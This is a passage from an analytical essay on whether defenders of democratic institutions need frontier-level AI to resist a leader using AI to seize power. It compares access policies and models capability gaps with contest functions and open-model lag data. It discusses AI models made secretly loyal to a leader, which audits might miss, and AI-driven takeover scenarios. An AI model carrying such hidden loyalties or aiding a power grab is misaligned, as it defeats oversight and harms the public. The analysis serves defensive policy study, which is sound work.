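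Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can live on investors' money for years, and that a government could tax the whole economy to fund a secret project. Another commenter gave him a stronger argument, which is that a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies do this when they keep their weights private and charge for access.

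Kokotajlo himself found the most damaging objection some months later. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 ideas that its rivals lack and everyone finds 10 a year, the project is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up to 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas, which it is unlikely to accumulate if most of its ideas come from public research. He withdrew the argument that a project could easily keep its lead, but still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it.

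A power grab also requires less than world domination. Someone who wants to rule one state has to overcome that state's institutions, perhaps for only a few days, and then commands its army. In the same later discussion, Kokotajlo explained that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not one at war with the United States. Christiano's reply makes it unlikely that a company could outgrow the rest of the world, but a company could capture the state it operates in while remaining a small part of the world economy. We don't know how far ahead its AI would have to be, and we can't estimate this from guesses about past wars, because no company has ever captured a state in this way.

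### Sharing the frontier with several bodies

People who accept that a lone leader is dangerous still disagree about who else should have frontier AI. Forethought favours shared access but would vary that access according to what the AI can do.

| What the AI is good at | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
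| Hacking | At first only those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military; others later |
| AI research | Company employees and auditors |
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is very high if only one person can use a dangerous capability, but that giving everyone access would also give it to terrorists and hostile states. It therefore wants several trusted users who monitor one another. Where even that is too risky, it says the trusted bodies should at least be able to read the logs of how others use the AI.

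The main weakness of this plan is that everyone uses the leader's model. A legislature with the same model as the president has equal AI, but if somebody has made the model secretly loyal to the president, the legislature will get worse answers than he does. It would have been better off with a weaker model that nobody had tampered with. Forethought recommends auditing the model, its training data and the code that produced it, but audits might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

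People with equal access to a model can also have unequal computing power to run it. Forethought warns that a few people might still have the advantage if they held most of this inference compute. A committee that can ask the model a hundred questions a day could not match an office that can run a million copies of it to work on one plan.

The leader might also withdraw defenders' access. Forethought hopes that contracts and habit would make this difficult, and that many would-be plotters would try only if an easy chance arose. If auditors and opposition legislators all lost their accounts in the same week, they would also know something was wrong, even if they no longer had the AI to find out what.

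### Giving it to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the case for wide access to powerful AI in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when he was in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own systems. He regards a balance of power as the basis of safety, and thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

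Zuckerberg also describes how an advantage could widen itself. He writes that an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, so a system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined. With a hundredfold gain, a system with a share f of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of 100f against 1 − f for everyone else, so it would outweigh them once f exceeded 1/101, or about 1%.

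Zuckerberg's remedy is for companies like Meta to build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By the arithmetic above, a majority would not be enough, and people's AI would have to receive the same improvements soon. Zuckerberg comes close to saying this when he suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. He adds that it is unclear why anyone should expect those systems to be benevolent.

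Meta's offer falls well short of open weights for its best models. Zuckerberg promises to release "some" open models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow with a version of its Muse Spark 1.2. Most people would use a personal agent that Meta runs for them, with a private mode that even Meta could not read. Meta would offer free versions and auction extra computing power, so a ministry or a large company could presumably outbid a local newspaper. Relying on Meta's agent would also give people little protection if the plotter worked at Meta. Zuckerberg intends to reduce that risk by letting Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

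Zuckerberg's plan also gives the government a head start. He proposes that companies give it unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He accepts that the government might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. This is sensible against criminals and foreign hackers, but if the plotter is a head of state, the head start gives him better AI than his opponents during the months when they most need to keep up.

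AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further on open weights. Companies had begun to release the weights of only their second-best models. OpenAI, for instance, released an open model two days before the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed. The article argues that the law should allow open models at the frontier by default and restrict them only where the evidence of harm is good and no milder measure would work. Otherwise, it argues, people will have to rent essential tools from a few companies and will be unable to inspect them for hidden faults such as backdoors.

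The article is concerned with dependence on big companies and does not discuss coups, but defenders would benefit from being able to inspect the best model and run it themselves. The article concedes that if progress requires ever more computing power, only a few rich companies will be able to build the best models, and they may stop sharing them. It also claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, which is hard to defend for hacking since Mythos. Open release would also not close the hidden part of the gap, because a company would still have the model to itself between training it and releasing it.

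Critics of Zuckerberg's essay mostly object that a balance among billions of people may not be stable. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, recalls how hard strategists worked to keep nuclear deterrence stable with two main players, and doubts that anyone could do it with 8.3 billion. He expects a destructive period before any balance emerged. He also argues that giving powerful AI to everyone and leaving it with a few rulers are not the only options, since elected governments can regulate access. That is a fair answer to Zuckerberg on crime and terrorism, but it helps defenders less when their elected government is the one seizing power.

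Wroe reports that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" from his strategy, and concludes that the strategy cannot be very reliable against other threats either. The exemption may come from Zuckerberg's newspaper article of 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which was part of the week of publicity Wroe was responding to. Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August contains no outright exemption. There he writes that companies should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, that governments should control dangerous materials and approve cures faster, and that the strategy should change if harmful examples emerge. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious problems.

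Zuckerberg treats biology differently. He offers no biological version of his thought experiments about lawyers and hackers, and he expects faster science to reduce the danger only in the long run. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable only if the first one is survivable. This is a strong reason against opening every frontier capability, but a weaker one against opening the legal and strategic skills that defenders would use most.

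### Keeping the lead on a trusted side

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, also treats relative capability as important, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that democracies should get ahead and stay ahead. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people repression has always depended on. But it sees the danger in the Chinese Communist Party, and it wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months.

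The paper estimates that American models are currently at least several months ahead. It attributes the small gap to Chinese companies' use of smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies lost access to these, Anthropic expects that the American advantage in computing power would widen the gap. The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and find better methods, and the resulting models then help to build their successors.

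Anthropic argues that a long lead is better than a close race. A state that gets a new military capability first can put it into use within weeks, so even a short period of exclusive access is valuable. Companies in a close race are also under pressure to skip safety tests, and Anthropic thinks China would be more willing to negotiate on safety if it were well behind. But Anthropic concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to use faster and more widely.

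The main objection to a lead for democracies is that particular companies and officials would hold it, not whole countries. Forethought notes that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually give the plotters control over the rest of the world. Anthropic wants democracies to lead by 12 to 24 months. By Kokotajlo's rough conversion, that would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution if progress were 15 to 30 times faster than it was then, and he thought a lead of about that size could be enough to conquer the world. Whoever seized power in the leading democracy would have this lead, and other states would be unable to resist because the policy had kept them behind.

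Both companies' proposals also suit their business. Chinese models compete with Anthropic's. Meta, which trails the leading developers, would benefit from Zuckerberg's call to protect distillation. Both companies support restricting chip exports to China, and Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He applies his idea of a balance of power to individuals and institutions, but not to rival states.

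Anthropic's policy would also hurt defenders inside the leading country. They might rely on Chinese open-weight models, which stay close to the frontier partly through methods Anthropic wants to stop. If the policy succeeded, a court or newspaper using one of these models would fall a year or two behind its own government, unless American companies released better open-weight models. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models closed, so defenders may lose this source whatever Washington does.

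## When extra capability stops mattering

A court whose model is a year or two behind its government's is worse off only if the extra capability changes the result of something the court has to do. A task may reach saturation, the point beyond which added capability barely improves the result. For example, a model that already finds every conflict between an emergency order and the statute it cites has reached saturation for that task. The sufficiency view and the relative-advantage view disagree about whether the decisive tasks saturate at a level the defenders' AI can reach.

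In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at MIT (2026) worked out when the gap between a richer and a poorer AI developer closes. They write about AI capabilities in general and do not mention coups. They found that two models can converge on one measure of a skill while drawing apart on another measure of the same skill.

### A growing budget and a fixed one

Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer that roughly triples its training spending every year with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Each year, better chips give both developers about 1.36 times as much computing power per dollar, and better training methods make that computing power go about 2.8 times as far. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year and the frontier developer's about 11.4-fold. After five years, the frontier developer has 243 times as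 much.

Let C₀ be the effective compute with which both start, g the yearly growth factor of the fixed-budget developer, and G that of the frontier developer. Let P(C) be a measure of performance that never falls as effective compute C grows. After t years the gap on that measure is

P(Gᵗ × C₀) − P(gᵗ × C₀).

A measure is "meek" if this gap shrinks towards zero over time for any starting point and any growth factors with G > g > 1. It is "mighty" if the gap stays constant or keeps growing. The name "meek" comes from the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.

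Assuming a fixed budget is probably too harsh on defenders, because the companies that make open-weight models also increase their spending. The classification still holds for any two growth rates, as long as both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

### Why every measure with a ceiling is meek

The idea began with an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, looked at training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They used a standard estimate of how loss falls with compute:

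L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can bring a developer's loss below 1.7. The frontier developer gets close to that floor first, but the fixed-budget developer eventually gets close too, and by then the frontier developer can barely lower its loss any further.

Fogelson and colleagues proved that the same holds for every measure with an upper limit. Let M be the lowest level that performance can never exceed. Performance never falls as compute grows, so with enough compute it comes as close to M as one likes. Better chips and methods make the fixed-budget developer's compute grow without limit too. A bigger budget therefore only gets the frontier developer close to M sooner, and the difference between the two developers' performance approaches zero.

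Measures without a ceiling need a finer test. Suppose performance equals log C. The frontier developer's score after t years is t log G + log C₀, the other's is t log g + log C₀, and the gap is t(log G − log g), which grows every year. Now take the logarithm again, so that performance equals log log C. The gap becomes

log(t log G + log C₀) − log(t log g + log C₀).

As t grows, the log C₀ terms stop mattering and the gap settles at log(log G / log g). With the growth factors above that is about 0.6, using natural logarithms. So log log C marks the border. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. (The theorem also requires that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction.)

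Very few useful measures without a ceiling would pass this test, because log log C hardly grows. It is about 4.05 when C is 10²⁵ and about 4.75 when C is 10⁵⁰. For practical purposes, the test is whether a defensive task's result has a ceiling.

### Accuracy, errors and long tasks

Most AI benchmarks give scores from 0 to 100%, so accuracy on them has a ceiling, which makes it a meek measure. Engineers often count the "nines" of reliability instead, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the error rate falls as a power of training compute, and that halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. If so, the number of nines rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, which makes it a mighty measure.

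Suppose both developers start with a 10% error rate, which falls in proportion to C^(−0.155), and their effective compute grows at the rates above.

| Years | Frontier error rate | Fixed-budget error rate | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Fixed-budget errors per frontier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.23% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.16% | 0.15 | 30 |

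After 20 years the two models are almost equally accurate, but the fixed-budget model makes 30 times as many mistakes as the stronger one. A legislative committee using either model to check one emergency order would not notice the difference. An auditor searching a million honest procurement records for signs of a plot would notice it if the errors are false alarms, because someone would have to investigate about 1,600 of them from the weaker model and about 50 from the stronger one.

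Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each step fails with probability ε, an AI has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right between checks, so she benefits less and less from better models. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and better models keep extending that time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

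Defenders can sometimes reorganize their work so that they need only good enough AI. Investigators who split a long inquiry into short pieces and check each piece can do much of it with such an AI, but this takes staff time that a leader with a more reliable AI would not have to spend.

Stakes can matter as much as error rates. Fogelson and colleagues consider an AI that misbehaves in a share ε of cases, with the harm from each case growing by a factor r every year. The expected harm after t years is ε × rᵗ. The same formula could apply to auditors who look for secret loyalties. If the share of tampered systems they miss halves every year but the damage each system can do triples, the expected harm still rises by half every year.

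### Beating a grandmaster and beating the leader

Chess programs show why extra strength matters less against a fixed opponent than against one that improves. One standard way to express playing strength is to imagine that each player holds lottery tickets and a random draw decides the game. A player with s tickets beats a player with u tickets with probability s / (s + u). In games without draws, nothing limits the number of tickets, and researchers have found that strength in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four rises as a power of training compute. Playing strength is therefore mighty, but the chance of beating a particular opponent is meek because it cannot exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to do that.

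Suppose the grandmaster has 1 ticket, the defenders' program 100 and the leader's 1,000. The defenders' program beats the grandmaster 99.0% of the time, and the leader's beats him 99.9% of the time. If the programs later have 10,000 and 1,000,000 tickets, both beat him at least 99.99% of the time. But the share of games the defenders' program wins against the leader's falls from 9.1% to 1%.

Kokotajlo's Elo ratings express the same odds on a logarithmic scale, where having ten times as many tickets is a 400-point lead. A win rate levels off as capability grows only if the opponent stays the same. A statute is like the grandmaster because it does not improve between readings. A leader who rewrites his orders after studying how the defenders' model reads them is more like the other program, because he can adapt.

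### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and a power grab may come sooner. On any meek measure where the two developers differ at all, the gap has to open before it can close. Gundlach and colleagues derived when the gap in training loss is widest:

t = ln(ln G / ln g) / (α × ln(G/g)),

where α is the exponent in the loss formula, 0.155 in their main case. With their growth rates this gives a little over three years from the point at which both developers had the same compute. With an older estimate of α they put the peak at about ten years.

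Fogelson and colleagues drew a similar curve for real tasks, using data from METR, an organisation that estimates how often AI completes tasks that take a skilled person a given time. By their formula, the frontier's lead in success rate on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and does not fall below 5 points until about 2034. They call these "stylized estimates, not forecasts", and faster progress than they assumed would bring both dates forward. Defenders could be in serious trouble for several years before their AI becomes good enough at a task.

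Evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models on a knowledge benchmark with the best available at a fixed low price and found that the gap had shrunk greatly. When they compared models by size instead, the gap was constant or growing, though they considered that data inconclusive.

The theorems also exclude positional rewards, which depend only on who is ahead, such as a government contract that goes to the best-scoring model. Even if every developer's score approaches the same ceiling, the frontier developer stays slightly ahead and wins every time. Convergence would not help the defenders if a power grab succeeded whenever the leader's AI was better by any margin. That assumption seems too pessimistic, since luck, mistakes and other people's decisions also affect the result.

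The proof that gaps close assumes that everyone benefits from better chips and methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier company may keep its methods secret, which would slow the others down, but they argue that the gap still closes eventually as long as shared progress does not stop altogether. For the same reason, they expect export controls on chips to delay a rival's progress on meek measures but not prevent it. A leader who controls a state could impose similar restrictions on his own citizens, and a delay of a few years may be enough for a power grab.

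Finally, attackers and defenders may rely on different skills. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one model might be better at finding software flaws and another at repairing them, so knowing that a skill will spread is not enough to tell which side will benefit. They also list quantities that may have no upper limit or may depend on each side's position relative to the other, namely the speed of an attack, the number of targets and the ability to adapt to active defenders. When the leader reacts to what defenders do, these quantities matter most.

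### Ratio and difference

Economists use contest functions to describe conflicts in which each side's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other's. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two kinds, which he thought could apply to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. His inputs were the resources each side committed. Here the inputs are instead the defenders' AI capability, d, and the leader's, a.

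In the ratio form, the defenders' chance of winning is

d / (d + a).

In the difference form, it is

1 / (1 + exp(k(a − d))),

where k sets how much a given difference matters.

Suppose the leader's AI stays twice as capable as the defenders' as both improve. The table compares a threshold task, which the defenders complete once their capability, d, reaches 50, with the two kinds of contest.

| Defenders (d) | Leader (a) | Threshold of 50 | Ratio form | Difference form, k = 0.05 |
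|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | fail | 33% | 38% |
| 100 | 200 | succeed | 33% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | succeed | 33% | almost zero |

In all three columns the defenders' AI becomes a hundred times more capable. On the threshold task, they go from failing to succeeding. In the ratio contest their chances stay the same, and in the difference contest their chances are ruined because the attackers' lead grows from 10 to 1,000.

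The table would look quite different if the leader kept a constant lead of 100. At (10, 110), (100, 200) and (1,000, 1,100), the defenders' chance would rise from 8% to 33% and then 48% in the ratio form, but stay at 0.7% in the difference form. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number does not affect the ratio form, and adding the same number to both does not affect the difference form.

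The difference form and the ratio form are the same function on different scales. Setting k to 1 in the difference form and replacing each capability with its natural logarithm gives the ratio form. "Twice as capable" therefore means little without a specified scale. On an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that stayed six months behind would trail by a constant 7 points, while the ratio of the frontier's score to its own would shrink.

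Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open, uniform ground where both sides have full information. He recommended the difference form where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Most power grabs fit the second description better. The difference form also seems more favorable to the weaker side, because it gives a side that commits nothing some chance of winning, while the ratio form gives it none. With k = 0.05, defenders with no AI (d = 0) would still have a 27% chance against a leader at 20.

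But this kind of refuge only helps against a small lead. Against a leader at 200, the same defenders' chance is about 1 in 22,000. An opposition that can hide from a police force with mediocre AI may be unable to hide from one with much better AI, so the conditions that favour defenders today may not protect them in the future.

Hirshleifer's general ratio form also raises both capabilities to a power m, which sets how decisive the contest is. A leader twice as capable wins two times in three when m is 1 and eight times in nine when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, and the contest becomes positional.

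Choosing between the forms from past conflicts would be difficult. Jia and colleagues report that researchers who fitted competing forms to the same data, including baseball results, could hardly tell the forms apart. Ewerhart and Sun conclude in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that the more plausible form may depend on the application. There is even less data on power grabs, and none on any involving advanced AI, so the choice has to come from reasoning about how each task works.

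### Starting ahead and covering every target

Both forms treat the sides alike, but defenders start with the law and existing institutions in their favour. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, studies contest functions in which one side has an advantage before it makes any effort. A simple version adds a fixed amount h to the defenders' capability, so that their chance of success is (d + h) / (d + h + a). With h = 30 and the leader always twice as capable, that chance is 67% at d = 10 and a = 20, 39% at 100 and 200, and 34% at 1,000 and 2,000. A fixed head start therefore helps the defenders a lot when both sides' AI is weak and very little when both are strong.

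A head start can also represent the possibility of a draw. Suppose a plotter has to win outright because a stalemate leaves the old constitution in force. Counting stalemates as victories for the defenders is then mathematically the same as giving them a head start of the same size, which is how Yu connects functions with draws to functions with head starts. So the defenders' advantage of only having to preserve the existing order, which the sufficiency view relies on, may fade as AI improves.

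An advantage that multiplies the defenders' effort would last longer. Jia and colleagues describe a judge who hears evidence from both sides and already has a view of who is probably right. In one version of the model, her confidence in the defenders after hearing the evidence is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a),

where π is her confidence beforehand, and d and a now stand for the strength of each side's evidence. If π is 0.8 and the leader's evidence is twice as strong, she ends up 67% confident in the defenders, whether the strengths are 10 and 20 or 1,000 and 2,000. An officer who hears rival claims about whether a coup is succeeding is in a similar position. His trust in the ordinary chain of command keeps its value however good the forgeries become, provided the leader's evidence improves no faster than the defenders'.

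Some contests turn into threshold tasks because the number of targets is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled attackers and defenders who search the same software for flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, the two sides search independently, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. If the defenders find d flaws and the leader finds a, the leader can expect to have a × (1,000 − d) / 1,000 usable flaws. Keep the leader twice as productive as the defenders until he has found everything:

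- When they find 100 and he finds 200, he has about 180 usable flaws.
- When they find 500 and he finds all 1,000, he has 500.
- When they find 900, he has 100.
- When they find all 1,000, he has none.

Better tools on both sides help the leader first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a weak stretch of the border. When both are larger, the defender can hold every stretch, which France's Maginot Line did not do in 1940. They show that the pattern appears whenever a fully defended point is safe, the defenders can eventually cover every point, the attacker can get through somewhere before they do, and the attack's success depends on getting through.

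The relative-advantage view relies on the leader's freedom to choose where to attack, which helps as long as any gap remains, while the sufficiency view relies on defenders closing every gap. Defenders may be able to fix every flaw in one program, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that nobody adds new ones in the meantime. A leader who decides which software the army buys can add flaws faster than defenders find them. There may also be no limit to the ways a leader can misuse a government's legal powers.

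### Which form each task has

Whether defenders need equal AI depends on the form of each task, and a single use of AI can involve tasks of several forms. Detection, advice and coordination can still be sorted provisionally, pending evidence on each.

Detection is a threshold task when the leader did not expect anyone to look, or cannot alter the records. For example, there is a limit to how well any model can match a bank's payment data against a list of weapons suppliers, and a model some months behind may already be close to that limit. Detection becomes a contest when the leader can forge the records or disguise the plot. Searching for a secret loyalty is probably a contest too, since whoever hides it can test it against the auditors' published methods. If the leader has few places to hide something, better AI on both sides should eventually favour the auditors, as it does with software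 flaws.

A governor deciding whether she must obey a leader's order mostly needs an AI adviser good enough to get the law right, although the leader may control the court that decides the question. Working out how he will respond if she refuses is a contest, because he has AI too, so relative capability matters. The difference form, in which the odds depend on the absolute gap in capability, is the more worrying possibility here, because a leader who can plan much further ahead may have an answer to everything her adviser suggests. She would do better to ask for plans that work whatever he does, such as sending copies of the order to every court and newspaper in the province.

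Of the defenders' tasks, coordination looks closest to having a threshold beyond which better AI adds little. Translating messages, keeping lists of officials who have refused and drafting strike instructions can only be done so well, and existing models are good at much of this work. The two sides compete over what people believe about each other. A leader with better AI can produce more convincing announcements of his own victory, and one with more computing power can produce more of them. The defenders' advantage is that people already trust particular colleagues, newspapers and courts, and a leader would have to destroy that trust before the attempt began.

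## Whether a constant lag becomes a growing gap

The defenders' chances in contests depend partly on whether the leader's advantage grows. Open-weight models have stayed within several months of the best closed ones since at least 2024. If AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same few months will mean a larger gap in capability. The leader may be able to cause that speed-up by using his AI for AI research.

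### How far behind open models are

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models on an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model's score, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had done as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

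A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a more lenient test and put the average lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index and found the latest date when the frontier was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required the open model's index score itself to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

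The difference in scores also suggests that four months is a low estimate. It averaged 8 points, which closed models take about seven months to gain at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length was 8 to 12 hours for closed models. Mozilla calculated that it doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

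If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because open developers have far less computing power, and the two rates may depend heavily on which models came out shortly before Mozilla's cut-off date. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. When Mozilla announced the first edition in July, it wrote that the performance gap had "narrowed to just 3%". But Business Standard (2026) reported that the gap had been close to zero in February 2025 and had since widened slightly to 3.3 percentage points.

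All these estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers can train their models to do well on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot see, and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. But other evidence also suggests that good scores can mislead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that seemed to erase the gap in early 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026, however, are good enough for much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich.

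The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months by comparing the best open model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before criminals get the same abilities without safeguards. The lag gives defenders no such time against a leader who already has those abilities.

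Open models lag further behind on other skills than on the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Business Standard reported that closed models kept an advantage in reasoning, finding information in very long texts and carrying out tasks with many steps. An investigator looking for a hidden plot would need all of these skills.

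Defenders may also be unable to run the best open model. Tom's Hardware reported that this model trailed the closed leader by three points on the index Mozilla used. But the best open model that fits on one server trailed the leader by 10 points, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor trailed by 23. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, so a small newspaper using its own computers might be up to a year behind.

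A lag in months is a poor measure of the latest jump at the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time since the frontier stood at 51, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach 60. If a company released a model ten times better than any other, the measured lag would be only one day longer the next day.

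### From months to multiples

Suppose that the frontier's capability doubles every T months. Capability could here mean the length of task that a model completes half the time. Starting from C₀, the frontier reaches C₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months, while a model that is m months behind reaches C₀ × 2^((t − m)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the gap as a ratio:

gap = 2^(m/T).

The table uses a four-month lag, then adds three months for the time a company has a better model before releasing it. Three months is only an illustration, since companies rarely disclose the true figure.

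| The frontier doubles every... | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The three hidden months widen the gap by about a third if capability doubles every seven months, but make it eight times as large if capability doubles every month. Secrecy therefore helps a leader more when AI improves faster. With Mozilla's figures of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time, frontier models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, or 2.5 times as long with the three hidden months.

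As long as T and m stay the same, the ratio stays constant but the difference grows. Suppose the frontier can complete 12-hour tasks, open models are four months behind, and capability doubles every four months. Open models can then complete 6-hour tasks. A year later, the frontier can complete 96-hour tasks and open models 48-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from 6 hours to 48 while the ratio is still 2. The growing difference hurts defenders only in contests of the difference form.

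If the doubling time changes, the formula still works when the exponent is the number of doublings the frontier completed in the last m months. So even the ratio can grow while the lag stays constant. Open models can remain four months behind, but the frontier used to double once in that time and now doubles two or three times.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forethought worries that a lead of months could come to represent an enormous gap. This depends on the doubling time getting much shorter. The argument that it will is that AI could do some of the work of AI researchers, who have ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. A company with such a model can run many copies of it before anyone else has an equal model. Its next model then arrives sooner and is better at research, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Rivals can do the same, but with weaker models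 and usually fewer copies.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 he judged the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

AI research also gets harder, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research h times as fast, but the next doubling takes b times as much work. Each doubling then takes b/h times as long as the one before.

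If h is 1.5 and b is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. Starting from four months, the first five doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.6 months, a little over 13 months in total. The frontier completes about 2.1 doublings in the last four of those months, so a model four months behind then trails by a factor of 4.4, up from 2 when doublings took four months.

If the values are reversed, with h at 1.2 and b at 1.5, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last. After the same 13 months, the model four months behind trails by a factor of only 1.6. So the same lag can lead to very different gaps, depending on whether better AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down.

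The first case cannot continue forever, because the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months. Something would slow progress first, probably the need to run experiments. Ho points out that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for the same chips. This limits the feedback, but also means a leader with more chips benefits more from it.

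These calculations assume that the trailing developer goes through the same speed-up four months later. But a developer with a tenth of the chips can run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so its doubling time might shorten less than the leader's. The lag would then grow, widening the gap more than the speed-up alone would.

### How followers keep up

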